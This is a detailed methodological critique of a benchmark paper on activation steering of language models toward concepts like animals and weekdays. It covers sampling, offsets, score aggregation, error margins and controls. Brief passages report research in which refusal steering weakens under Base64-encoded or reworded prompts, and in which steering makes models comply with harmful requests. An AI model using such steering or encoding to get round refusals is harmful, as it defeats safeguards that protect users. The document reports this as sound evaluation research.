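This favors the direction, because stronger steering usually lowers the instruction score and one-sided samples might be less varied. Still, on two models the subspace's whole advantage could come from steering the direction the wrong way half the time. A run that sampled only the positive side would show whether it does.

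The same rule hurts sparse autoencoders more. An autoencoder only adds its decoder vectors, but a sample centred on the origin subtracts each one half the time. With four features, only one sample in sixteen has all four signs right. The rule also affects ReFT-r1, which was trained to steer in one direction. ReFT-r1 scored below DiffMean-r1 on all four models, the reverse of their order in AxBench.

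### Rank, and how the best rank was chosen

For the affine methods, scores hardly changed between rank 1 and rank 16, with slight improvements at higher ranks for some concepts. A rank-1 affine subspace is a line, but unlike DiffMean-r1's, it passes through the concept's mean instead of the origin. Since this line does nearly as well as a 16-dimensional subspace, the number of dimensions cannot explain much of the affine methods' lead over directions.

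The ANIMALS test rewards a mix of animals, which can arise without directions that separate one animal from another. On Gemma-3-1B, the isotropic baseline had no such directions, yet its diversity was 1.53, the same as for DiffMean over pairs. The results therefore do not show that ANIMALS has only one dimension. Steering to a chosen animal would probably depend much more on rank, but MAxBench does not test this.

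For each method and concept, Appapogu and colleagues chose the rank with the highest mean MAxBench score and reported that same score. The reported score is therefore the best of five for a method tested at five ranks, while DiffMean-r1, ReFT-r1 and the baselines have only one score each. If all five ranks were equally good and their measured means differed only by chance, the best of five independent means would exceed the true value by about 1.16 standard errors on average.

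On DAYS, the affine scores vary by 0.01 to 0.03 between versions of the data, so the standard error over ten versions is at most 0.01 and the bonus from selection is negligible. Even if the scores for other concepts varied by 0.2, the bonus would be about 0.07, which is less than the smallest gap between DiffMean over pairs and DiffMean-r1 (0.12, on Llama). Selection is therefore unlikely to account for the main result, although this calculation understates the uncertainty because the ten versions use the same five test prompts and share many sentences.

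The mixture of factor analysers differs because each rank has its own trained mixture and so selects a new region. If each region independently had a 30% chance of suiting the concept, at least one of five would suit it 83% of the time, and reporting only the best rank would hide the failures of the others. Someone using the method without a benchmark would get worse results than those in the table. An easy remedy is to choose the rank using the five validation prompts that Appapogu and colleagues already used to choose the steering strength.

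### What a zero offset removes

Appapogu and colleagues reran each affine method with its offset set to zero and its basis unchanged, and scores fell on all four models. They conclude that much of the affine advantage comes from the offset, and that where the samples are centred may matter more than the directions they spread in.

But setting the offset to zero changes two things at once. Activations in a language model are usually not centered on the origin, because they share a large component whatever the text is about. The mean activation for animals contains both this component and whatever is specific to animals.

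Suppose the common component is 10 units along one axis and animals add 4 units along another. An ordinary activation, from a prompt with no animals in it, is then (10, 0), and the mean for animals is (10, 4). With α at 0.5, and averaged over the random part of the sample, the result depends on the offset as follows:

| Offset | Steered activation, on average | Common component | Animal component |
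|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of animal activations, (10, 4) | (10, 2) | Intact | Half of its full size |
| Zero, (0, 0) | (5, 0) | Halved | None |
| Mean of unrelated text, (10, 0) | (10, 0) | Intact | None |

MAxBench compares the first two rows. A drop in score between them could mean that the animal component matters, that damage to the common component matters, or both. Running the third row would separate these explanations, but Appapogu and colleagues don't report doing so, and they leave other ways of choosing the offset to future work. The mean of their random-noun sentences would work well as the offset, because those sentences also stop just before a final noun and so share much of the animal sentences' format.

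The component scores are partial evidence on this question. On Gemma-3-1B, the methods centred on the origin produced less fluent text (1.33 for DiffMean-r1 and 1.44 for sparse autoencoders, against 1.83 to 1.94 for the five affine methods), as one would expect if pulling activations towards the origin damages them. On Llama, DiffMean-r1's fluency was normal, at 1.75. In both models, concept scores account for more of the overall difference than fluency does, but the methods also differ in their bases, so these scores can't replace the missing run.

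### What the theory of affine steering predicts

The averages in that small table follow from the steering rule. Because the random part of a sample averages to zero, the steered activation is on average

(1 − α)h + αb = h + α(b − h)

where h is the activation before steering and b is the offset. With b at the concept's mean, the average activation moves towards the concept. With b at zero it moves towards the origin, by the same amount for animals, countries and weekdays. In that case, only the random part of the sample can carry anything about the concept.

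Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, derived the best affine way to steer from one concept to another under a particular definition of best. They required that the steered activations have the same mean as natural activations of the target concept, which is the condition for a linear classifier to be unable to tell the two apart. Among all affine functions that achieve this, they looked for the one that changes the activations least, measured by average squared distance. The answer is a plain shift:

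h → h + μ(target) − μ(source)

If the mean activation has to move by a vector δ, the individual moves must average δ. Their average squared length is smallest when every activation moves by exactly δ.

Interpolating towards the concept's mean therefore moves the average activation a fraction α of the way along this optimal shift. The theory supports centring samples on the concept and explains why centring them on the origin would do badly. It equally supports the usual form of DiffMean-r1, which adds the difference between two means. Singh and colleagues' justification does not cover the MAxBench version, which samples both signs and interpolates.

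Their theorem concerns concepts with two values and says nothing about variety. A second result comes closer to what a multinomial concept needs. When Singh and colleagues required the covariances to match as well as the means, the best function also stretched and squeezed the activations. In one dimension it is

h → μ(target) + (σ(target) / σ(source)) × (h − μ(source))

where σ is the standard deviation of each group. The steered activations then have the target's spread as well as its centre. For ANIMALS, much of that spread consists of the differences between animals. A sampler built on the same idea would give each direction its natural width, whereas MAxBench gives every direction in the basis the same one.

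Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, show why the common component also needs care. A standard way to remove a concept is to delete the part of the activation that lies along the concept's direction s:

h → h − (h · s)s

They prove that this gives the least disruptive linear removal if the activations have a mean of zero and vary equally in all directions. Otherwise it can disturb activations that have nothing to do with the concept. For example, if the mean activation is (10, 0) and the concept direction is (0.6, 0.8), their dot product is 6, so the formula moves the mean activation by 6 units. The general solution measures activations relative to their mean, so it leaves the mean activation unchanged.

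Gaintseva and colleagues give a reason to centre on the mean of all activations, and Singh and colleagues give a reason to shift towards the mean of one concept. MAxBench's offset does both, so its results cannot show how much each contributes.

### Why others subtract the common component

Other researchers have improved steering by removing the common component, which looks like the opposite advice. In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) averaged the activations for a set of texts, such as sports stories, subtracted the average for general text, and used the result as a steering vector. The method needs no opposite concept, so it suits genres and, by extension, animals.

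Without the subtraction, the vector mostly captured what all text has in common. At layer 29 of GPT-2 XL, the vectors for science fiction and for sports both pointed most strongly to the same five tokens, including "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". After the subtraction, the science-fiction vector pointed to words such as "humankind" and "interstellar", and the sports vector to "victorious" and "cheering".

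Centring the mean can improve vectors that make a model perform a task, such as answering "England:" with "London". At layer 15 of GPT-J, accuracy over six tasks was 29.2% with the plain mean and 45.7% with the centred mean. Most of the gain came from two tasks, naming capitals and translating from English to French. Centring did not help at every layer, and the size of the common component did not predict which layers would benefit.

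The two results are consistent because the steering formulas differ. Jorgensen and colleagues add their vector to an activation that already has the common component, so leaving that component in the vector would count it twice. Appapogu and colleagues replace part of the activation with the sample, so a sample without the common component would weaken that component in the result. Interpolating towards an uncentred mean b needs no separate subtraction, because the common component cancels in b − h. Anyone who uses the MAxBench offset in an additive method should therefore subtract the mean of general text first.

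### How much the basis matters

Appapogu and colleagues compared the affine methods with the isotropic baseline to measure what the basis contributes. On Gemma-3-1B, the baseline scored 1.39, not far behind the affine methods and ahead of several linear ones. They take this as indirect support for the view of concepts as prototypes. The baseline's score collapsed on the other models, and they conclude that the centre may not be enough for those models without the right directions.

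The component scores suggest that the collapse had other causes:

| Isotropic baseline | Concept | Fluency | Instruction | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 1.12 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.53 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.36 | 1.62 | 1.77 | 1.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.17 | 0.64 | 1.38 | 0.99 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.69 | 1.02 |

The text was mostly broken on Llama and Qwen. On Gemma-3-27B it was readable and followed the instruction better than any other method's, but it seldom mentioned the concept. The search over steering strengths may have selected a very weak one for Gemma because anything stronger damaged the text.

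Too much noise would explain both patterns. If random movement has the same width in each dimension, spreading it over all d dimensions instead of k makes it √(d/k) times as long. With 4,096 dimensions and a rank of 16, that factor is 16. Appapogu and colleagues do not say how they set the width for this baseline. If they used a width similar to that of the other methods, the samples were overwhelmingly noise, and the result is weak evidence about whether the centre is sufficient.

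A fairer control would keep the centre, width and rank but replace the recovered basis with random directions. Steering to the mean without noise would also be informative. If random directions steered as well as PCA, the recovered basis would add nothing that MAxBench can detect.

The five affine methods scored similarly, which shows that their bases are interchangeable for this purpose. This doesn't establish that the basis is unimportant, since random bases might still be worse. PCA and a linear probe choose their directions for different reasons, but all five methods learn from the same sentences, so their subspaces may overlap a good deal.

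The mixture of factor analysers also changes the centre, because its centroid comes from general text. On Qwen, it had a concept score of 1.34, compared with 0.94 to 1.01 for the five affine geometries, but its instruction score was lower. A mean over quiz-like sentences is evidently not always the best centre.

The embedding baseline tests whether the input embeddings of the names are enough for steering. It scored lower than the affine methods on every model, and Appapogu and colleagues infer that the space they steer in contains more than token identity. The baseline is a weak test of this inference, though the inference may well be right. Input embeddings come from the bottom of the network, while the steering takes place in middle or late layers, where the same information may lie in other directions and at a different scale. If a model's embeddings are much shorter than its later activations,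 their mean is close to the origin, and the baseline has the same problem as a zero offset. On Llama, the baseline produced fluent, on-topic text but scored only 0.22 for the concept.

### The weekday spline

Appapogu and colleagues report spline scores only for DAYS. They fitted one spline to all seven days and others with some days withheld. The affine methods were also fitted with some days withheld.

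| Method, DAYS only | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spline, all seven days | 1.93 ± 0.01 | 1.71 ± 0.05 | 1.73 ± 0.03 |
| Spline, some days missing | 1.84 ± 0.02 | 1.69 ± 0.06 | 1.64 ± 0.03 |
| Factor analysis | 1.84 ± 0.01 | 1.80 ± 0.01 | 1.72 ± 0.03 |
| DiffMean over pairs | 1.76 ± 0.03 | 1.81 ± 0.01 | 1.71 ± 0.02 |
| Mixture of factor analysers | 1.51 ± 0.03 | 0.32 ± 0.13 | 1.55 ± 0.04 |
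| DiffMean-r1 | 1.33 ± 0.07 | 1.39 ± 0.09 | 0.55 ± 0.10 |
| Prompting | 1.87 ± 0.01 | 1.86 ± 0.02 | 1.80 ± 0.02 |

On Gemma-3-1B, the paper ranks DiffMean over pairs second, with a score of 1.81. No other affine method or baseline scored higher, so a spline must have come first.

In their abstract, Appapogu and colleagues call manifold steering competitive with the best methods, which the scores support. Their claim that the spline has the highest overall performance on DAYS when it has all the days is too strong. Averaged over the three models in the table, the spline is level with factor analysis at 1.79 and behind prompting at 1.84. On Llama, it scored below all five affine methods, the lowest of which reached 1.75.

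The complete spline was fitted on every weekday, including those withheld from the affine methods. When the same days are withheld from the spline, it compares even less favourably, tying with factor analysis on Gemma-3-27B and losing to it on Llama and Qwen.

The earlier weekday experiments may explain why a flat cloud does so well on a concept that forms a loop. They suggest that Mistral and Llama respond mainly to the angle around the loop and much less to the distance from its centre. A wide cloud around the centre covers all the angles about equally, so it should produce all the days about equally often. If so, staying on the curve brings little benefit in this test. Following the curve matters more when someone wants to move from one chosen day to another, as in manifold steering.

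### Prompting and model size

In their prompt, Appapogu and colleagues told the models to make the concept the central subject of a one-sentence answer, and gave three worked examples. The examples for ANIMALS bring lions, hawks, ants, cats and pigeons into answers to questions about religion, dropped food and restaurants. Steering uses no examples, and its strength fades as the text goes on.

On Gemma-3-1B, prompting often failed to bring in the concept at all, with a concept score of 0.67 against 1.64 for the best affine methods. The prompted text was fluent and relevant to the question, so the small model evidently answered and ignored the request. Changing its activations got round that weakness. On the larger models, nearly every prompted answer contained the concept:

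| Model and method | Concept | Instruction | Instance diversity | Category diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B, prompting | 1.99 | 1.66 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Gemma-3-27B, DiffMean over pairs | 1.34 | 1.69 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompting | 1.98 | 1.56 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DiffMean over pairs | 0.94 | 1.70 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B, prompting | 1.95 | 1.28 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
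| Qwen-3.5-4B, DiffMean over pairs | 0.99 | 1.42 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Prompting gets the highest concept score, but its responses are somewhat less relevant to the instruction, most clearly on Llama and Qwen. Prompted models also name a wider range of instances, while steered models spread their mentions more evenly over the categories. Part of this difference may be an artefact, because only high instance diversity requires many mentions. But the difference would also be expected if prompted models fall back on familiar kinds of animal, such as mammals and birds, while random sampling does not.

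How far steering lags behind depends heavily on the concept. If the overall means weight the six concepts equally, removing the published DAYS scores gives the average for the other five.

| Model | DAYS, prompting | DAYS, DiffMean over pairs | Other five, prompting | Other five, DiffMean over pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.87 | 1.76 | 1.73 | 1.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.86 | 1.81 | 1.68 | 1.10 |
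| Qwen-3.5-4B | 1.80 | 1.71 | 1.57 | 1.17 |

On Llama, affine steering comes within 0.05 of prompting for DAYS but falls short by 0.58 on the other concepts. The same models readily write about those concepts when prompted, so the shortfall must come from the steering: the recovered geometry, the way of sampling from it, or the choice of layer.

Prompting scores rise with model size, but the four models come from three families, and only the two Gemma models can be compared fairly directly. From the smaller Gemma to the larger, prompting improved from 0.98 to 1.75, while DiffMean over pairs fell from 1.59 to 1.45. Appapogu and colleagues steered each model at a single layer, so DiffMean may have scored lower on the larger Gemma because that layer was less suitable. They also did not include newer methods that have since beaten prompting on AxBench's concepts, such as training the steering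 to imitate a prompt.

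## What sampling scores show about reliability and what they miss

A high MAxBench score means only that, with one sampling rule, one steering strength, one layer and five prompts, the steered texts on average mention the concept, read well, respond to the prompt and vary. In their abstract, Appapogu and colleagues go further and write that affine subspaces "steer more reliably" than single directions or linear subspaces. Judging reliability also requires knowing how often steering works, which prompts it fails on and whether it still works when conditions change, and an average can hide all of this.

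### Equal scores for different behaviour

Suppose method A gets a concept score of 1 on every text, while method B gets 2 on half of its texts and 0 on the other half. Both get 2 for fluency and for following the instruction, and both have a diversity score of 1.5. The average concept score is 1 in each case, so the MAxBench formula gives both methods the same result:

4 / (1/1 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1.5) = 1.5

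If we leave out diversity and average the harmonic means of the individual texts, method A still gets 1.5, but B drops to 1.0 because half of its texts score 0.

Neither calculation shows which method is better. A text about a Jaguar car gets a concept score of 1, so method A's texts might never mention a real animal, while half of method B's do. Reporting the share of texts at each score would make this difference clear.

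The MAxBench paper publishes both kinds of average. It describes the MAxBench score as a harmonic mean taken directly over the four component scores, and it also gives an "AxBench" score for the first three. It doesn't state the order of averaging for the AxBench score, but that score is almost certainly an average of harmonic means computed for each response. For DiffMean over pairs on Gemma-3-1B, the average scores are 1.64 for concept, 1.87 for fluency, 1.43 for instruction and 1.53 for diversity. The harmonic mean of all four is 1.60, close to the published MAxBench score of 1.59. The harmonic mean of the first three is 1.63, far above the published AxBench score of 1.22.

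Scoring text by text can explain that gap. If every score were either 0 or 2, and failures on the three criteria were independent, the text-by-text average would be 1.10. Differences between concepts cannot explain the gap, since they would lower the result by only about 0.01 on this model.

On this reading, the averages in the AxBench column also put bounds on how many texts failed. A text scores 0 if it gets a 0 on any criterion and between 1 and 2 otherwise, so an average of 0.69 means that between 35% and 69% of the texts avoided a zero. The table applies this calculation to DiffMean over pairs.

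| Model | Harmonic mean of the three averages | Published AxBench score | Texts with a zero on some criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 1.63 | 1.22 | 39% at most |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.57 | 1.11 | 45% at most |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.36 | 0.83 | 17% to 59% |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 1.30 | 0.69 | 31% to 66% |

The text-by-text scores still support the claim that affine subspaces steer *more* reliably than a single direction. DiffMean-r1 scores 0.41, 0.56, 0.56 and 0.27 on the same four models, although sampling it in both directions probably explains part of why it scores lower. But DiffMean over pairs fails outright on at least 31% of texts on Qwen, which is too many to call it reliable in the ordinary sense.

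Prompting's lead also grows when scores are computed text by text. On Qwen, prompting scores 1.61 and DiffMean over pairs 1.26 by the MAxBench formula. Text by text, they score 1.38 and 0.69, so prompting scores twice as high. The ratio is nearly the same on Llama (1.70 against 0.83).

### How much 150 texts can show

Suppose 80% of the 150 texts behind a MAxBench score, 30 for each of five prompts, succeed by some criterion. If the texts were independent, the 95% margin of error would be

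1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 150) = 0.064

or about 6 percentage points. But texts that answer the same prompt are probably not independent. An instruction about gardening leaves more room for an owl than one about tax law, and this affects all 30 texts together.

Let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of two texts from the same prompt, and m the number of texts per prompt. The variance of the average is then larger by a factor of

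1 + (m − 1)ρ

With m = 30 and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 3.9. The margin of error is multiplied by the square root of this factor and becomes about 13 points, and the 150 texts give as much information as 38 independent ones. A correlation of 0.1 is not extreme, since it means that success rates vary between prompts with a standard deviation of about 13 points. For example, one prompt might succeed 67% of the time and another 93%.

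Sampling more points per prompt hardly helps, while using more prompts helps a lot:

| Prompts × texts per prompt | Total texts | Margin at ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 30 | 150 | 12.6 points |
| 5 × 300 | 1,500 | 11.3 points |
| 30 × 5 | 150 | 7.6 points |
| 150 × 1 | 150 | 6.4 points |

Spreading the same 150 texts over 30 prompts would narrow the margin more than generating ten times as many texts from the original five. Even a 13-point margin is too narrow for five prompts, because the variation between prompts is estimated from only five success rates. The usual correction replaces the multiplier 1.96 with 2.78, which gives a margin of about 18 points.

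The ± values in MAxBench's tables do not include this uncertainty, because every version of a concept is tested on the same five prompts. For example, the spread of 0.01 for factor analysis on DAYS with Gemma-3-27B shows that the score barely depends on which days are missing from the data, but a different set of prompts could raise or lower the scores of all ten versions together.

Comparisons between methods are more reliable than absolute scores. All methods use the same prompts, so a prompt that is difficult for every method lowers all their scores, and its effect largely cancels in the differences between them. The choice of prompts still affects the comparison if one method handles questions well and another handles requests for stories well. Publishing scores for each prompt would let readers check for this, and would require no new scoring because the judge has already scored every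 text.

### Prompts on which steering backfires

Research on binary behaviours suggests that the effect of steering can vary widely between prompts. In his master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) studied 36 sets of two-option questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. He steered Llama 2-7B-Chat by adding the difference between its mean activations for answers that showed a behaviour and for answers that didn't. He measured the effect on each question as the change in the logit difference, which measures how strongly the model prefers the answer that shows the behaviour.

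*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports a positive average effect, but 29% to 43% of the questions shifted the wrong way, depending on the kind of prompt used to build the vector. In the six data sets that were hardest to steer, about half of the questions shifted the wrong way, and the average effect was negative for some kinds of prompt. Each combination of data set and prompt kind had 250 training questions and 500 test questions, so small samples are an unlikely explanation.

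The figures show that steering can have a positive average effect even when it moves the logit difference in the wrong direction on a third of inputs. They are not failure rates in MAxBench's sense, because the logit difference can move slightly in the wrong direction without making the other option more probable, which leaves the answer unchanged.

Some of this variability comes from the behaviour being steered. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan et al., 2024) measured the effect of steering on each question in 40 data sets. Data sets where the effect varied widely between questions in one model tended to show wide variation in other models too. This correlation was only moderate, while the average effects were highly correlated between models. If the same holds for multinomial concepts, a method's good score on DAYS is weak evidence of its reliability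 on PLANTS, even in the same model.

Braun found two warning signs that an experimenter can check before steering. The first is that the difference between the activations for the two answers in a training pair points in different directions from pair to pair. The more similar these directions were, the more reliably the average difference steered the model. The second is that activations for the two kinds of answer are poorly separated along the steering direction, which also made steering less reliable. Braun concludes that steering vectors fail when a straight line is a poor approximation to how the model represents the behaviour. His evidence is a correlation across data sets, so other differences between the behaviours could also contribute.

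The first check extends naturally to many values. Subtract the mean activation for unrelated text from the mean for each animal, and compare the results. In the toy example, with unrelated text near the origin, the vectors for lion and owl have a cosine of 0.88, since both consist mainly of what animals share. One would expect such a concept to respond well to steering towards its centroid, and a concept with lower cosines to respond less predictably. Running this on MAxBench's data might help to explain why DAYS is so much easier to steer than the other concepts on Llama. (The different kinds of prompt are also a reason for caution about the quiz clues: Braun compared seven kinds and got vectors that pointed in noticeably different directions for the same behaviour, though they steered about equally well.)

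### The same steering under changed conditions

MAxBench's test prompts come from the same collection as its validation prompts, so its scores don't measure how well methods work when the wording or format changes. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) was designed around this problem. It uses separate calibration data to choose one steering strength for each method, then keeps that strength fixed in all later tests. The chosen strength maximises a fixed quantile of the scores across several data sets instead of the average. A low quantile favours a strength that works acceptably on the weaker data sets over one that works very well on a few.

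Each method must then pass three tests: producing the target behaviour on ordinary inputs, preserving the model's accuracy on general benchmarks such as MMLU, and keeping its effect when the inputs change. These changes include giving the model a new role, rewriting the prompt template, translating the question and encoding it in Base64, which represents text as letters, digits and a few symbols.

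Ding and colleagues tested vectors added at one layer, using multiple-choice questions and fairly old models. Their combined results for refusal cover two steering methods on four models. All eight combinations failed the first test, four passed the second, and one passed the third. The first test requires a high absolute score, an improvement over no steering, and low variance, so a method can fail it even after a substantial gain.

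The table gives the average probability of the refusing answer for one of the methods, contrastive activation addition, which adds a difference in means.

| Model | No steering | Steered | New role | New template | Base64 | Worst result ÷ steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
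| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.83 |

A new role or template changed the result moderately, sometimes for the better. Base64 encoding brought every model's score to about 0.5, the score expected from guessing between two options. The models may have been unable to read the encoded questions, in which case the drop has little to do with steering. Their unsteered scores on encoded questions would show whether they could read them, but the comparison doesn't include those scores.

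The ratio in the last column, which decides the third test, has a related weakness. Only Gemma-7B passes, but its final score is about the same as the other models'. Its ratio is higher because its starting score was lower. Llama-2-7B-Chat would have had a ratio of 0.84, better than Gemma's, even if it had lost the whole effect of steering and returned to 0.65. A fairer measure would subtract the unsteered score under each condition before dividing.

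Ding and colleagues' results are therefore weaker evidence of fragility than one would expect from the number of failures, but their procedure is worth copying. For MAxBench, one could keep α and the recovered geometry fixed while giving the model the same instructions in French, in a longer conversation or with a different system prompt. One could then report the worst condition next to the average, with unsteered text in each condition as the baseline. One could also choose α by its worst score across the validation prompts instead of its average score.

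### A control with unrelated nouns

Appapogu and colleagues checked whether the scores reflect real concepts by fitting every multidimensional method to the sentences that end in unrelated nouns and steering with the result. Because these nouns form no concept, the researchers expected low scores. They also expected the scores to improve with rank, since unrelated words should need more dimensions.

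This pattern appeared on Gemma-3-1B and Llama. On Gemma-3-27B, however, and for some methods on Qwen, the nouns scored higher than some of the real concepts. The researchers suggest that these concepts may have a geometry that none of the methods assumes, or that the methods failed to recover their geometry.

Both explanations address why the real concepts scored low, but the nouns may also have scored too high. Words such as "book", "city" and "computer" turn up in ordinary answers, so the nouns could score well with little steering. The paper prints judging rules for the six concepts but none for the nouns, and a rule that accepted any everyday noun would pass almost any sentence. The diversity formula also makes scores harder to compare, because its maximum differs between concepts.

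Whatever the cause, the control makes a high MAxBench score for ANIMALS weak evidence that the model has one representation of animals. The centroid of almost any set of words might make a model more likely to use such words, whether or not the model treats them as a group.

A more informative control would be to score the existing texts again, using each of the six concept prompts to judge the texts from all seven geometries, including the one for nouns. Steering with the ANIMALS geometry should give a high score for animals, and scores for countries and vehicles no higher than in unsteered text. Texts from the noun geometry should score low for most concepts, although its nouns include "bird", "bus" and "train". The only new texts needed are unsteered ones for the baseline.

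### Unrelated content and other side effects

The same grid of scores would show whether steering towards animals also brings in countries or vehicles, which the concept score ignores.

Steering behaviours often causes side effects of this kind. *SteeringSafety* (2025) tested five methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B and found that all of them changed behaviours they did not target. Steering against hallucination unpredictably shifted the models' political views, and steering that made a model comply with harmful requests often damaged its moral judgement. Social behaviours were the most vulnerable, degrading by up to 76%. Steering a model to mention animals seems less likely to affect its political views, but a score that only measures whether animals appear would not detect such a change.

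### Changing one value and nothing else

MAxBench also does not test whether a method can control which animal appears. Benchmarks that swap values are stricter. RAVEL, the best known of them, tests whether a method can separate the attributes of an entity, such as a city's country, continent and language.

In a swap, we run the model on a prompt about Tokyo and record the part of the activation that supposedly holds the country. We then run it on a prompt about Paris and replace the same part with the recorded one. The model should now answer "Japan" if the prompt asks which country Paris is in, but still answer "French" if it asks for the language.

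RAVEL scores the two requirements separately, as *HyperDAS* (2025) describes:

- The *Cause* score is the share of swaps that change the targeted attribute as intended.
- The *Iso* score is the share of swaps that leave an untargeted attribute alone.

These correspond roughly to completeness and exclusivity, but each swap has one correct answer. Mentioning a country somewhere in the text is not enough.

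Mueller and colleagues included a version of this task in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*, 2025). Their results for the country attribute in Gemma-2-2B show why the second requirement matters. Replacing the whole activation scored around or below 50% at every layer, because it also carries over the language and continent. The supervised method DAS reached high accuracy in the middle layers. Shafran and colleagues' MFA results for continents, countries and languages come from tests of this kind, so there is already some evidence that a region-based method can handle particular values.

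Less rigid geometries may do better still. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition based on the same benchmark, in which methods that used non-linear functions during training improved substantially on earlier results. MAxBench found little difference between its affine methods, but the competition results suggest that swaps could distinguish methods that get similar sampling scores.

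A swap test for ANIMALS would need prompts with definite answers, which the quiz clues provide. One could take a clue for a lion, replace its coordinates in the animal subspace with those from a clue for an owl, and check whether the model answers "owl". Rank should matter much more in this test than it did for sampling.

The same idea can test whether a geometry covers animals that were missing from the data, which counting unseen animals in random samples cannot establish. A researcher can fit the subspace without any birds, find the point in it closest to the owl's centroid, steer open-ended text to that point and count how often an owl appears. If the model writes about owls, the subspace learned from mammals, reptiles, amphibians, fish and insects also covers owls.

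### Whether the model itself uses the subspace

Researchers often want to conclude from successful steering that the model represents the concept in the recovered subspace. One reason to think so is that later layers must respond to the subspace, or changing it would have no effect. However, their response to an artificial change may involve mechanisms that are inactive when the model reads ordinary text.

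A small example shows how even a perfect swap can mislead. Suppose three coordinates of an activation are relevant to lions and owls:

| Coordinate | Lion | Owl | Effect on later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | −1 | None |
| y | 0 | 0 | Strong, but y is always 0 in ordinary text |
| z | 1 | −1 | The one the model normally relies on |

The model answers "lion" if z + 1.5y is positive and "owl" if it is negative. Giving the owl the lion's position along the direction halfway between the x and y axes adds 1 to both x and y, so the owl becomes x = 0, y = 1, z = −1. Now z + 1.5y is −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, and the model answers "lion". The swap changes the answer without changing z, the only coordinate that the model uses on ordinary text.

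We can expose the mistake by removing the information instead of replacing it. To do this, we set the position along this direction to 0, its average for the two animals. The owl becomes x = −½, y = ½, z = −1, which gives −0.25, so the model still answers "owl". It also still answers "lion" for the lion, so it evidently doesn't need this direction.

Removal has the opposite weakness, because it can make a subspace that the model uses appear irrelevant. If a model stores two copies of the same information and uses both, removing one may leave its answers unchanged. The two tests are therefore most convincing together. If changing a subspace can change the answer, and removing it destroys the answer, the model very probably uses that subspace.

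MAxBench's data could be used for such an experiment. On the original clues, Gemma-3-27B's most probable next token was right for 82% of animal sentences and 92% of country sentences. Setting every activation's coordinates in the animal subspace to those of the centroid should sharply reduce accuracy on the animal sentences and leave accuracy on the country sentences almost unchanged. Random samples are less suited to the question because they may be unlike natural activations.

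### The sampler, the layer and the judge

Testing two or three sampling rules on the same geometry and adding the missing control for the offset would help show where a score comes from. A baseline with no geometry would also be useful. It would choose one of the 30 animals at random and steer towards its centroid. If this baseline scored as well as a fitted subspace, the subspace would have added nothing that the score measures.

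Another limitation, which Appapogu and colleagues acknowledge, is that they tested only one layer per model, whereas Mueller and colleagues measured DAS at every layer and Wu and colleagues used two layers per model. A method could easily look worse than another because its best layer was not the one tested.

The last source of error is the judge. Suppose it recognises 95% of texts that contain an animal, and wrongly finds an animal in 5% of the others. A method with a true success rate of 80% then appears to succeed 77% of the time, and one with a true rate of 10% appears to succeed 14% of the time. These error rates shrink the differences between methods by a tenth but don't change their ranking.

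The ranking of the methods can change if the judge makes different errors on different methods, for instance if it scores garbled text too high. The five affine methods scored so similarly that a small bias would be enough to reorder them. Diversity scores are more sensitive to these errors, because each wrongly extracted animal can count as a new instance. Human labels for a few hundred texts, spread across the methods, would show how large the problem is. With 200 texts and 95% agreement between the judge and the human labels, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points.

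### A reporting checklist

Someone who publishes sampling scores for a multinomial concept could address most of these problems by reporting the following:

- the share of texts at each concept, fluency and instruction score, and the share that succeed on all three
- the order of averaging, and whether the score combines averages or averages the scores of single texts
- results for each prompt, with at least 30 prompts and a margin of error that treats texts from one prompt as related
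- the same scores for unsteered text, for unrelated nouns and for random directions around the same centre
- scores for the other concepts in the same texts
- the sampling rule, width, strength and layer, with results for at least one alternative to each
- the worst result after rewording or translating the prompts, without choosing a new strength
- how often the model produces a chosen value, including values that were missing from the data
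- agreement between the judge and human readers, separately for each method
- the extracted mentions, so that others can recompute the diversity score

Most of these items need only texts and scores the experimenter already has. The tests with reworded prompts and chosen values need new runs, and they matter most to anyone who plans to use the steering outside the benchmark.
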